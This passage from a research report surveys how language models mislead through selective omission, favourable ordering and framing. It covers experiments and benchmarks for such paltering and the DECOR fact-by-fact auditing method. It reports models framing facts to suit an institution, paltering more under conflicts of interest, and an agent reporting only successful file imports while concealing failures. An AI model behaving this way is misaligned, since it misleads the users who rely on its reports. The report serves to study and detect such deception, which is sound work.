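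Across 12 model configurations, the goal hardly changed which facts the models included. The balance of favourable and unfavourable facts moved by about one fact in every eleven summaries in the model with the largest shift, and not at all in GPT-5.4. The order and wording changed more. When each favourable fact was paired with each unfavourable one, the goal put the favourable fact first in roughly 4% to 17% more of the pairs. The models also described the facts in terms that suited the institution, as when "just $8,900" makes a cost sound small. The summaries still contain the same facts, so these changes mislead only readers who respond to order or tone, as many people do.

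The models in *JANUS* had little reason to leave anything out, because six short facts fit easily into a summary. The results therefore don't show that models rarely omit inconvenient facts. A model that condenses a 200-page report has to omit almost everything, so even a slight preference for favourable material could exclude much of the unfavourable material. The shopping assistant was similarly free to leave things out, because a recommendation needn't mention every feature of every product.

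Liang and colleagues found a clearer effect when they gave models a conflict of interest by telling them to serve both a customer and a company. This raised paltering by 9.7% in GPT-4o-mini, and unverified claims by over 26% in both that model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking models to reason before they answered didn't make them more candid either, and it raised paltering in GPT-4o-mini by 11.5%.

### Deciding what a model should have said

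Most tests of deception in language models look for false statements. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks, the standard task sets researchers use to compare models. All 50 tested for false content, but only nine tested for omission. Three addressed statements that are true but misleading, though none as its main subject.

A tester can show that a sentence is false by comparing it with the facts. Omission is harder to test for because the tester must decide which facts the model should have included for this listener. Any reply leaves out countless true facts, most of them rightly. Misleading emphasis is harder still, because the tester must judge what the listener will infer.

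*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with software tools, has an explicit rule that an omission counts as concealment only if the model knew the missing fact before it replied, the fact is material, and the reply would reasonably leave the user with a false understanding. Brevity, politeness and real uncertainty don't count as concealment.

One of its examples concerns an attempt to import ten files, of which only eight succeed. A model that reports all ten as imported has stated a falsehood, while one that reports eight successes and two failures has been honest. A model that reports only the eight successes is harder to judge. This could be harmless if the user remembers asking for ten files and will notice the gap, but it could conceal the failures from a user who asked for "everything in the folder" and may think the job is finished.

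Researchers have found two ways to make this judgement more manageable. *JANUS* sets the list of relevant facts in advance, so a tester can count which ones a summary includes. This required checking by hand that each of the 960 facts could plausibly affect the decision. *Machine Bullshit* also measures whether shoppers made worse choices, which requires knowing the best choice but not listing everything the assistant should have mentioned.

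Shi and colleagues recommend that every benchmark of factual claims have a parallel version that tests whether the model reported all the relevant facts and framed them fairly. A model's score on the original poorly predicts its score on the parallel version.

### Auditing a reply fact by fact

An auditor who knows what information a model had can examine how the reply treats each piece of it. *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) automates this, drawing on McCornack's information manipulation theory, which describes deception as a covert breach of Grice's maxims. One model breaks the available information into single facts and weights each from 1 to 3 by how much the reply's main claims depend on it. Another gives each fact four scores from 0 to 1, for whether the reply omits it, distorts it, steers away from it, or makes it vague. *DECOR* averages the four scores for each fact, then takes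 a weighted average over all the facts.

Applied to the car seller from the start of this report, the method might give a weight of 1 to the smooth drive, 2 to the cold start and 3 to the two breakdowns. The seller's reply states the first two facts accurately and omits the third. If the auditor treats this purely as an omission, the breakdowns score 1 in one respect and 0 in the other three, which averages 0.25. The score for the whole reply is:

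(1 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.125

This score is low on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the seller has hidden the most important fact. It would still stand out if honest replies scored close to zero. Cai and colleagues found that averaging the four scores worked better than taking the highest, because misleading replies tend to combine several mild forms of manipulation. Averaging would benefit a speaker who omits one fact and states everything else plainly.

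The test of *DECOR* used 600 replies that a DeepSeek model had written in situations with some incentive to deceive. Human experts had labelled each reply as deceptive or honest. Given a random deceptive reply and a random honest one, *DECOR* scored the deceptive one higher 93.5% of the time. Asking the same auditing model directly whether a reply was deceptive achieved 89.9%. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor, *DECOR* reached 97.4%.

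These replies included distortions as well as omissions. When Cai and colleagues removed each of the four scores in turn, accuracy generally fell most without the distortion score. The figures therefore don't measure how well the method would detect a speaker who never says anything false.

*DECOR* did much worse on longer conversations. On 47 dialogues about matters such as fraud and product promotion, it ranked a deceptive dialogue above an honest one only 65.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some simpler methods did worse than guessing. A speaker with ten turns can spread the omissions across them, so that no single reply leaves out anything remarkable.

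The method also requires the information the model started with. A company that runs a shopping assistant has the product table and can compare it with what the assistant told each customer. The customer has only the reply and would have to find the missing facts elsewhere to detect an omission.
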